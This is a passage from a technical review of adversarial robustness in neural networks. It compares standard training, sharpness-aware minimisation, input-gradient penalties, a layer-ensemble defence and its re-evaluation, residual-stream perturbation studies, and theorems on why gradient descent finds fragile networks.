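At p = 0.9, a loss gradient of length 0.5 gives a distance of 0.44, and one of length 0.1 gives 2.2. So at equal confidence, a gradient five times smaller means that the boundary is about five times further away. Without matching confidence, the comparison can be badly wrong, because a gradient of length 0.01 corresponds to very different distances:

| Probability of the correct label | Estimated distance if the gradient has length 0.01 |
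|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 0.9999 | 0.09 |

To compare two networks, one can group held-out examples by p and compare the gradients within each group. If the networks' confidence hardly overlaps, one can first choose a temperature for each that minimises its loss on held-out data, as Raina and colleagues do. With more than two classes, checking the margin ratios also helps, because loss gradients can cancel between classes.

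Some gains in robustness survive recalibration. Raina and colleagues trained a film-review classifier at a temperature of 200, which pushed its class scores further apart. After recalibration, its accuracy under the word-substitution attack was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for a similar network trained at the usual temperature. Ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that input-gradient penalties and defensive distillation defend against certain attacks in qualitatively different ways, and that distillation can leave a network more vulnerable than one with no defence.

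Confidence can also affect tests of Peng and colleagues' claim about ordinary training. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, enlarging the last layer's weights lowers the cross-entropy loss further and can shrink the feature gradients without moving the decision boundary. Stopping two networks at the same training loss makes their average confidence more similar, but their confidence on individual examples can still differ. If training makes the network less sensitive to its hidden features, the gradients should fall among examples with the same p, and the margin ratios, scaled by the spread of the features, should rise.

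## How networks trained without adversarial examples fare under attack

Gradients and margins only estimate how robust a network is, so researchers check the estimate by attacking the network. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because a better attack may cause errors that the stated one missed.

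### What makes an attack test credible

The usual test for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack: two versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary; and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

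A weaker attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training had 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Both attacks could change the input by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞.

The size of the perturbation matters just as much. RobustBench allows 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Several results below instead use a limit of 32/255 in ℓ2, or a total length of about 0.125, while the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations about 14 times as long. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 32/255 changes each colour value by about 0.6 of a level on the 0–255 scale. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests each network at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255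 and 8/255, which shows how quickly accuracy falls as the perturbation grows.

The same paper argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate results under AutoAttack, because Square Attack needs no gradients. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary network, but not for every defence. One defence described below kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 11% under an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence being tested. A network with anything unusual between the picture and the prediction, such as randomness or a special rule for combining outputs, needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

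### Standard training

Standard training gives almost no protection against attacks that change images by the usual amounts. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a standard-trained Swin Transformer, a type of vision Transformer, on ImageNet. The model classified 84.19% of unaltered pictures correctly but none under AutoAttack, even when the attack could change each colour value by only one level, or 1/255 of the range.

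They also measured the loss gradient at the input for three publicly available pairs of networks. Each pair had the same architecture, with one network trained normally and the other adversarially. They summed the absolute values of the gradient's entries, a quantity that determines the first-order effect of an ℓ∞ attack.

| Network | Average gradient, standard | Average gradient, adversarially trained | Accuracy under AutoAttack, standard | Accuracy under AutoAttack, adversarially trained |
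|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 0% | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 0% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 0% | 59.6% |

Even if standard training shrinks input gradients, it leaves them 53 to 104 times larger than those of the robust networks. If the stability argument for large learning rates holds, a tenfold increase in the rate would shrink the gradient's length by a factor of only about 3.

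The standard ResNet-50 also shows that a network can have a small gradient on a single example and still be vulnerable there. A ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 failed on 0.25% of the pictures, and the average gradient on those pictures was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than on the rest. AutoAttack then fooled the network on every picture, so the small gradients had kept PGD from finding harmful perturbations that did exist.

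Standard networks do somewhat better on small images under small perturbations. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, found that a standard ResNeXt-34 kept about 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, but only 1% at 8/255. The difference from ImageNet is likely due in part to the number of values an attacker can change, which is 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 in a 224 × 224 image.

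The optimiser also makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, another ResNet variant, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with AutoAttack, using ℓ2 perturbations of up to 32/255. Its accuracy under attack was 31.7% after training with SGD and 13.9% with Adam, although both versions classified about 94% of unaltered pictures correctly. This fits the idea that SGD escapes sharp minima faster than Adam, but the two runs also used different learning rates, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the networks' feature gradients.

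These failures show that standard training cannot be relied on to protect a network against attacks on its inputs. Peng and colleagues' claim about hidden features could still be true, because the early layers might magnify a tiny change to the image into a large change in the features.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flat minima bring robustness, then training that looks for flatter minima should bring more of it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

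minimise over w the maximum of L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

At each training step, SAM approximates the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. It computes the gradient of the batch loss, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. Near a minimum with curvature λ, the highest loss within distance ρ is ½λρ² above the loss at the minimum. With ρ = 0.1, this increase is 0.5 if λ is 100 and 0.005 if λ is 1, so minimizing the highest nearby loss favors flatter minima.

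Away from a minimum, SAM's objective is roughly L + ρ‖∇L‖, where ∇L is the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights. SAM therefore penalises a quantity related to the weight gradient that limits the feature gradients. This penalty limits the feature gradients only indirectly, because weight gradients from different examples in a batch can cancel.

Zhang and colleagues compare SAM with adversarial training in a simple linear classifier. The data have one robust feature, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, and n weak features, each with a mean of η times the label and a variance of 1. An attacker who can move each value by η can remove the information in the weak features but cannot change the sign of the robust one. Standard training gives the robust feature a weight of

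ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη),

relative to the sum of the other weights. Adversarial training with perturbations of size ε replaces η with η − ε, which increases this relative weight. SAM with a small radius ρ multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ². For η = 0.1, adversarial training at ε = 0.05 doubles the weight, while SAM at ρ = 0.3 raises it by only 6%. Adversarial training would achieve the same 6% with ε = 0.0057. The model predicts that SAM helps, but much less than adversarial training of ordinary strength.

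Experiments support this. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with perturbations of four small sizes. The adversarial training in the last column used perturbations of up to 1/255 in ℓ∞.

| Test on CIFAR-100 | Standard | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 76.9% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
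| ℓ2, 16/255 | 44.5% | 57.0% | 67.4% |
| ℓ2, 32/255 | 21.2% | 36.2% | 61.5% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 60.4% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 1.7% | 6.5% | 46.6% |

SAM improved accuracy in every row, including on unaltered images. But at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255, its advantage over standard training had shrunk to about 5 points, while that of adversarial training was still 45. If SAM's advantage kept shrinking at this rate, little would remain at the usual limit of 8/255.

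In a larger 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues tested robustness using AutoAttack with an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 32/255. With ρ = 0.4, SAM raised the PreActResNet-18's robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, from 11.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 2.5% to 10.3% on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Greater confidence alone is unlikely to explain these gains, because AutoAttack includes attacks that do not depend on the scale of the network's scores.

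The gains were smaller in other architectures. A wider ResNet improved from 39.6% to 42.0% on CIFAR-10, and DeiT, a vision Transformer, from 21.3% to 24.2%. The PreActResNet-18 figures in the same comparison match those for ρ = 0.1, so the smaller gains may partly come from a weaker SAM setting. The paper also reports two different results for ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% and 57.8%, so small differences between settings are weak evidence that one is better.

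SAM also made a text classifier for film reviews more robust. The success rate of one word-substitution attack fell from 22.7% to 17.1%. Another attack still succeeded 74.5% of the time, down from 84.1%.

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM when accuracy on unaltered images matters most, because adversarial training always lowered it. But the loss can be small if the adversarial training is mild. On CIFAR-100, training against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 16/255 gave 74.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 57.9% under AutoAttack at 32/255. SAM at ρ = 0.5 was 3.5 points more accurate on unaltered images, at 77.8%, but about half as accurate under attack, at 30.1%.

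### Flatter minima through data augmentation

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its pictures, can also lead to flatter minima. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that this is why some kinds of augmentation improve robustness. They prove that every input change of length up to γ has the same effect on the output as some change of weights. The weight change may have to be longer than γ by a factor of the largest singular value of the output's derivatives with respect to the input, divided by the smallest singular value of its derivatives with respect to the weights. If this factor is 50, a minimum that is flat out to a distance of 1 covers input changes only up to a length of 0.02.

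One study trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation and measured flatness in three ways. PixMix, which mixes each picture with complex patterns, gave a flatter minimum than standard training on all three measures. Accuracy rose from 22.3% to 34.8% under an ℓ2 PGD attack but fell from 1.5% to 0.5% under an ℓ∞ PGD attack. Across all the datasets and augmentations, the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on at least 98% of the pictures.

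Even under ℓ2 attack, a flatter minimum did not always improve accuracy. On TinyImageNet, PixMix again gave a flatter minimum, but accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 42.1% to 36.4%. On ImageNet, that accuracy rose by less than one point. Yoo and Yoon used only PGD for these tests, so the ℓ2 gains might be even smaller under AutoAttack.

### A strong correlation for a different kind of flatness

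Stutz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robustness. But all of their networks had undergone adversarial training, and they measured the flatness of the loss on adversarial examples, not of the ordinary training loss.

To compute the measure, they randomly change the network's weights, attack the altered network afresh, and record how much its loss on adversarial examples rises. They limit the change in each layer to half the length of that layer's weight vector, so that the measure doesn't depend on how the layers are scaled. The rise correlates with the unaltered network's loss on adversarial test examples across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly with a ResNet-18.

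Measuring the flatness of the ordinary loss instead lowered the correlation to 0.27. Flatness of the adversarial loss accounts for about 72% of the variance between networks, and flatness of the ordinary loss for about 7%. Standard training can only favour flatness of the ordinary loss, since it never computes the adversarial loss.

Networks trained with the methods the study lists in detail correctly classified between 37% and 51% of test images under AutoAttack. A correlation within this group helps explain why some adversarially trained networks keep their robustness on new data better than others, which was the study's purpose. It cannot predict where a standard network, with robust accuracy near zero, would fall.

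The study also found that raw curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, did not correlate with robustness across networks. Rescaling the weights of the basic adversarially trained network changed this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

### Penalising the input gradient

Penalising the loss gradient tests its role in robustness more directly than looking for flat minima does. A penalty on ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's entries, lets a network train on ordinary examples while keeping a first-order estimate of the adversarial loss low.

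Finlay and Oberman added the square of this sum to the training loss. Computing the exact derivative of a gradient penalty requires a second round of differentiation, which takes a lot of computation, so they estimated the gradient from the change in loss over a small step in the input. They tested each picture with PGD and three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. Their ResNeXt-34 had 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, and 41.3% at 8/255. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 77.1% and 54.0%, but took 12.1 hours instead of 5.2 and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures more.

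The ImageNet experiments used a version of the penalty suited to ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 2/255, a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty had the correct label among its top five guesses for 47.2% of images, compared with 9.8% without it. At 8/255, the figures were 4.1% and 1.1%. These tests came before AutoAttack, which might have lowered the figures.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that a penalty can nearly match adversarial training on ImageNet. They started from a pretrained Swin-B and trained it on unaltered or ordinarily augmented pictures with the loss

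0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 corrects for the scaling of the pixel values. This equals 0.8 times the ordinary loss plus one and a half times the estimated worst-case rise. They compared the result with a Swin-B trained on adversarial examples made with three PGD steps, and tested both with AutoAttack in ℓ∞.

| Training of Swin-B | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
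|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. It still took about two and a half times as long per batch as standard training and lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 6 points.

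This comparison is close to a causal test of the input gradient's role in robustness. The training method changed while the architecture and data stayed the same, and the penalised network never saw an adversarial example. The network remained robust under AutoAttack, so its robustness was not merely an effect of high confidence. Its accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the permitted perturbation grew, as expected from a working attack.

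Gradient size only partly explains robustness, though. The adversarially trained network was 3.6 points more robust than a slightly more strongly penalised network, despite having a slightly larger average gradient. On misclassified pictures, the adversarially trained network mostly had large gradients, while the penalised network often had small ones.

In another experiment, they trained a Swin-B so that the gradient of a likely class's score followed the edges in the picture, without penalizing the gradient's size. The model kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The training may have shrunk the gradient indirectly, but the result suggests that the gradient's direction also matters.

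The experiment concerns the gradient at the input and does not show how much the gradients at hidden layers fell. By the chain rule, the penalty can reduce the input gradient by making the later layers less sensitive to their features or by making the early layers magnify input changes less. Measuring the feature-gradient norm in the standard and penalised Swin-B would show how much each effect contributed.

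### Why smooth activation functions matter

Earlier gradient penalties had worked poorly on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function. They took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU (smooth functions of similar shape), and fine-tuned each version before applying either method. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

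| Activation | Penalty, unaltered | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only 1 point with adversarial training. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how the input gradient changes with the weights. In a ReLU network, part of that change happens in jumps, when a neuron switches on or off. The derivative of the penalty treats the set of active neurons as fixed, so it omits these jumps. With GELU, a neuron's slope changes gradually, so the derivative includes these changes.

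Finlay and Oberman's penalty nevertheless worked on ReLU networks for CIFAR-10. This may be because they estimated the gradient over a step of finite length, so some of the kinks along that step also affect the estimate.

A gradient penalty can also fail because of the training settings. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even in smooth networks when the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. A failed attempt with a penalty is therefore weak evidence that small gradients do not help.

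### Defences that use the intermediate layers

Some methods try to get robustness from a network's hidden layers without a gradient penalty. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, observed that when an attack makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car, the features in the middle layers still look mostly like those of a dog. They therefore trained a separate linear classifier on each of several layers and combined the classifiers' predictions. The network also received each picture at several resolutions, with random noise and shifts.

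CrossMax, the rule for combining the votes, limits the influence of any one layer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The released version outputs the third-highest result for each class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞, using a ResNet-152 without adversarial training. These figures were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained networks.

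The observation about dogs and cars does not show that the middle layers are robust, because the attack targeted only the final output. An attack on the combined classifier has to target every layer it uses, and the defence made that difficult by masking its gradients.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* attacked networks trained with the released code. On 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, accuracy was 88.9% without an attack and 61.8% under AutoAttack. Each change to a PGD attack, still limited to 8/255, lowered it further:

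- PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%.
- Finding the perturbations on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then applying them to the real defence, left 32.6%.
- Averaging the gradient over many random versions of the input left 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss left 11.3%.

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each picture left accuracy at 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 47.9% under AutoAttack but fell to 13.6%. The remaining accuracy is above the 1% that Finlay and Oberman found for a standard network at the same size, so the defence may give slight protection, but far less than originally claimed.

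A test of the original attack would have shown that it often missed adversarial examples. The evaluators retrained the defence's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures. Its failure to find one on the real defence was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

Attacks can also contain mistakes. In the first version of the re-evaluation, a bug allowed perturbations larger than the stated limit. The evaluators now save the finished adversarial images and use a separate program to check the size of the perturbations and run the defence on the images, which is a simple precaution for any robustness test.

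*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also relies on the middle layers. It classifies pictures by the path their features take through the layers of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. It reports 46.1% accuracy on adversarial examples, compared with 4.9% for the network's usual output and 50.74% for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.24% to 80.01%. The result would be important if it held against an adaptive attack on the path classifier. Perturbations that fool only the usual output can't show whether it would, for the same reason as in the example of the dog and the car.

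### The main results side by side

The table lists the results for which the network, data, and perturbation norm and size are all known. Robust accuracies are comparable only between rows with the same network, data, attack and perturbation size.

| Training or defence | Network and data | Attack | Unaltered | Attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Swin-B, ImageNet | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 84.2% | 0% | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
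| Gradient penalty | Swin-B, ImageNet | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.8% | 51.6% | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Adversarial | Swin-B, ImageNet | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.2% | 56.1% | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Standard | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Best of four, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.6% | 1.1% | Finlay and Oberman |
| Gradient penalty | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Best of four, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 91.0% | 41.3% | Finlay and Oberman |
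| Adversarial | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Best of four, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 83.7% | 54.0% | Finlay and Oberman |
| Standard (SGD) | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 94.5% | 31.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 94.7% | 51.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Adversarial (ℓ2) | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
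| Standard (SGD) | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 76.5% | 11.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 78.7% | 25.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Adversarial (ℓ2) | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Layer ensemble | ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 88.9% | 61.8% | *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* |
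| Layer ensemble | ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 88.9% | 10.9% | *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* |

SAM's 51.8% and the gradient penalty's 51.6% are very different achievements despite the similar numbers. SAM's figure is for perturbations that change each value of a small picture by about half a level on average, while the gradient penalty's is for changes of up to four levels to every value of a large picture.

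### Perturbing the hidden features directly

Attacks on images test the whole network, so they cannot show whether a hidden layer is robust. Some recent experiments on language models change the hidden features x^l directly. In a Transformer, these features are the residual stream, the running sum that each block takes as input and adds to.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) measured how a model's output changed as its first-layer features were shifted step by step from those of one prompt to those of another. In trained models, the output stayed almost the same over a wide region and then changed sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with more training and were sharper in larger models.

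This is some of the most direct support for the idea that ordinary training makes later layers tolerate small changes in their input. But the same experiment shows that a small gradient doesn't indicate how close a feature is to a boundary, because the gradient is small everywhere inside a region. Sharper boundaries also mean that sensitivity has become concentrated in narrow places, and it may not have fallen overall.

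The experiment is also relevant to whether activation sparsity indicates robustness. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, while the gates of hundreds or thousands of neurons changed sign along it. Most of these sign changes hardly affected the output, so the pattern of active neurons is a poor predictor of where the output will change.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) turns a feature at an early layer towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, then measures the effect at the second-to-last layer. A turn of 10 degrees moves the feature by about 17% of its length. Small turns have little effect, and earlier work cited in the paper found that this tolerance is more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. The experiments report the median response across 30 short prompts, which can hide a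 few prompts where small turns have a large effect.

The direction of the change also matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Gurnee with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a feature from a few learned components. Replacing a feature with its imperfect reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. A deliberate search could find even more damaging directions, since the reconstruction was not chosen to do harm.

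*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) measured how much features at different depths of image networks change when the picture is corrupted, for example by noise. The share of features that stayed stable was high in the shallow layers and fell steadily with depth. Corruptions are not attacks, but the result suggests that a disturbance can grow as it passes through the network. A small change to the picture may therefore become too large for a deep layer to tolerate.

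None of these experiments searched for the worst-case change to a hidden feature. A test of implicit adversarial robustness could run PGD on x^l, limiting the perturbation to a fraction of the spread of the features at that layer. It should use an objective based on class scores and include a gradient-free search. Repeating the test at several layers, in networks trained with different learning rates or with SAM, would show whether smaller feature gradients are associated with greater robustness.

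An attack on x^l can reach features that no permitted change to a picture could produce, so the picture may still be safe even if the attack succeeds. If the attack fails at a given radius, one can compare that radius with how far attacks on the picture move the feature. Changes of a single level are enough to fool a standard Swin-B on every ImageNet picture, and this comparison would show whether the early layers magnify those changes or the later layers are themselves fragile.

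## What theorems say about the solutions gradient descent finds

In simple models, one can construct a robust network by hand and then prove whether training reaches it. Attacks show that standard networks fail, but they don't show whether training could have found a robust network for the same data. Most of the proofs concern two-layer networks and data in well-separated clusters, so if training doesn't find a robust network, overlapping classes can't be the reason.

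### Margins in the space of weights

Most of the proofs study gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. For two-layer ReLU networks with logistic or exponential loss, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved where it leads. Once the training loss is low enough that every example is classified correctly, the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. The limiting direction is a stationary point of this problem:

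minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, f is the network's output, and y_i is the label, +1 or −1. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but is not necessarily a minimum.

In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy these constraints also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. In a network with hidden neurons, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples.

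### Neurons that average over clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) applies this result to data in k clusters. Each cluster has a single label and a centre of length √d, where d is the input dimension, and the centres are nearly perpendicular. A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per cluster can classify almost all new examples correctly and withstand ℓ2 perturbations of length √d/8. Gradient flow also finds a network that classifies new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes almost all of its predictions. The gradient flow result holds for any width and any initial weights from which training reaches a low loss, as long as each label has a fixed share of the clusters.

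A small example of the mechanism has 100 perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, with 50 in the positive class and 50 in the negative class. A network can classify them with two neurons. The first sums the input's inner products with the positive centres, and the second does the same for the negative centres. The output is the first neuron minus the second. At a positive centre, the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0.

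A shift of length 0.1 can lower the input's inner product with every positive centre by 0.01 and raise its inner product with every negative centre by 0.01. The first neuron then falls to 0.5 and the second rises to 0.5, so the output is zero. Any longer shift in this direction changes the label. With k clusters, the output reaches zero when the shift has length 1/√k.

In Frei and colleagues' robust network, each neuron computes four times the inner product of the input with its cluster's centre, minus 2, so it is active only when the inner product exceeds ½. The same shift in the input lowers the output from 2 to 1.96, and the neurons for the other clusters stay off.

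The harmful direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so the same vector, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on almost every example and on every network that gradient flow might reach. Frei and colleagues connect this to universal perturbations and to the observation that perturbations often transfer between networks.

The theorem's conditions are restrictive. If the data has 3,072 input dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, the cluster centres are perpendicular, and the noise has standard deviation 1/√d in each dimension, the conditions allow at most nine clusters. However, the same behaviour appears in experiments that don't meet these conditions.

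Frei and colleagues show that the trained network is sensitive to all the cluster directions at once, but they do not identify which network training produces. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) do so in *Feature Averaging* for exactly perpendicular centres, proving that gradient descent from small initial weights makes every positive neuron point along the average of the positive centres and every negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, but it assumes a fixed second layer, very small steps and a number of inputs that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰.

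Li and colleagues also prove that training on cluster labels, instead of the two class labels, makes the neurons separate the clusters and gives the best possible robustness up to a constant factor. They construct another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is still fragile, so the finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness, and the bias of gradient descent toward certain solutions helps here.

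In their experiments, ResNet-18 networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes were more robust at telling two groups of five classes apart than networks trained only on the two group labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also train on ten labels, and they have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation sizes. If averaging also causes this lack of robustness, it must happen within classes too.

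### A fragile network with a smaller gradient

The earlier paper *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves a similar result for individual training examples instead of clusters. If m training examples are nearly perpendicular and have length √d, every stationary point of the margin problem has a perturbation of order √(d/m) that changes the labels of all of them. The theorem requires m to be at most about d/3, even when the examples are exactly perpendicular. In experiments with random data and m as large as d^1.5, a single small vector still changed the labels of all the examples nearest the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

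To explain the result, Vardi and colleagues compare two networks on d perpendicular examples, half of them positive. Both networks have one neuron pointing towards each example, and second-layer weights of 1 or −1. In the robust network, the neuron for example x_j has first-layer weights 2x_j/d and a bias of −1. In the fragile network, it has weights x_j/d and no bias, so this network satisfies the same constraints with smaller weights.

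The comparison also tests what we can learn from gradients. The table shows the results for d = 10,000, using logistic loss and the usual software convention that a ReLU's slope at zero is zero.

| Quantity at a training example | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a positive example | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the output's gradient at the hidden layer | 100 | 100 |
| Length of the output's gradient at the input | 0.02 | 0.01 |
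| Trace of the loss Hessian | about 1,970 | about 1,970 |
| Distance estimated from margin and input gradient | 50 | 100 |
| Perturbation needed to change the label | at least 50 | about 1.4 |

The two networks have the same loss, confidence, hidden-layer gradient and Hessian trace. The fragile one has the smaller input gradient, and its estimated distance to the boundary is about 70 times too large. It is fragile because every example lies exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons. A small shift towards the 5,000 negative examples switches on 5,000 neurons, each of which contributes a little. The gradient at the example includes none of these neurons.

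This does not depend on the examples lying exactly at the thresholds. If every neuron has a bias of −0.0001, with slightly larger weights to keep the outputs at 1, all the derivatives exist and are almost unchanged, but a shift of about 2.1 is still enough to change the label.

The averaging network is easier to detect. In the example with 100 clusters, its output at a positive centre is 1 and its gradient has length about 7.1. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimated distance of 0.14, compared with a true distance of 0.1. This margin ratio can therefore detect averaging, but it can miss many neurons that are about to switch on. Searching a short distance around the input would find both problems.

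### A different activation function gives a robust network

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study the same kind of clusters but replace ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU. For an input of length 1, pReLU multiplies a neuron's ReLU output by c^{p−1}, where c is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. This is ordinary ReLU when p = 1, but at larger p a neuron responds much more weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

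This changes which way neurons turn early in training, while the weights are still small. Suppose the training examples are exactly the cluster centres, and let c be the cosine between a neuron and a centre of its own class that activates it. Each such centre pulls the neuron with strength proportional to c^{p−1}, so relative to its current size, c grows at a rate proportional to c^{p−2}, minus a term common to all these centres. At p = 1, smaller cosines grow faster in relative terms, so they even out and the neuron ends up pointing towards the average of these centres. At p = 3, larger cosines grow faster, so the neuron ends up pointing towards the nearest centre. For cosines of 0.6 and 0.5, c^{p−2} is 1.67 and 2 at p = 1, but 0.6 and 0.5 at p = 3.

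A pReLU network with its neurons at the cluster centres is much more robust than the averaging network. In the example with 100 clusters and p = 3, the shift of length 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 0.99³ − 50 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.97. Min and Vidal prove that, for tight clusters and any p ≥ 2, such a network withstands perturbations of length up to almost √2/2 ≈ 0.71. No classifier can do much better, because centres of opposite classes are only √2 apart.

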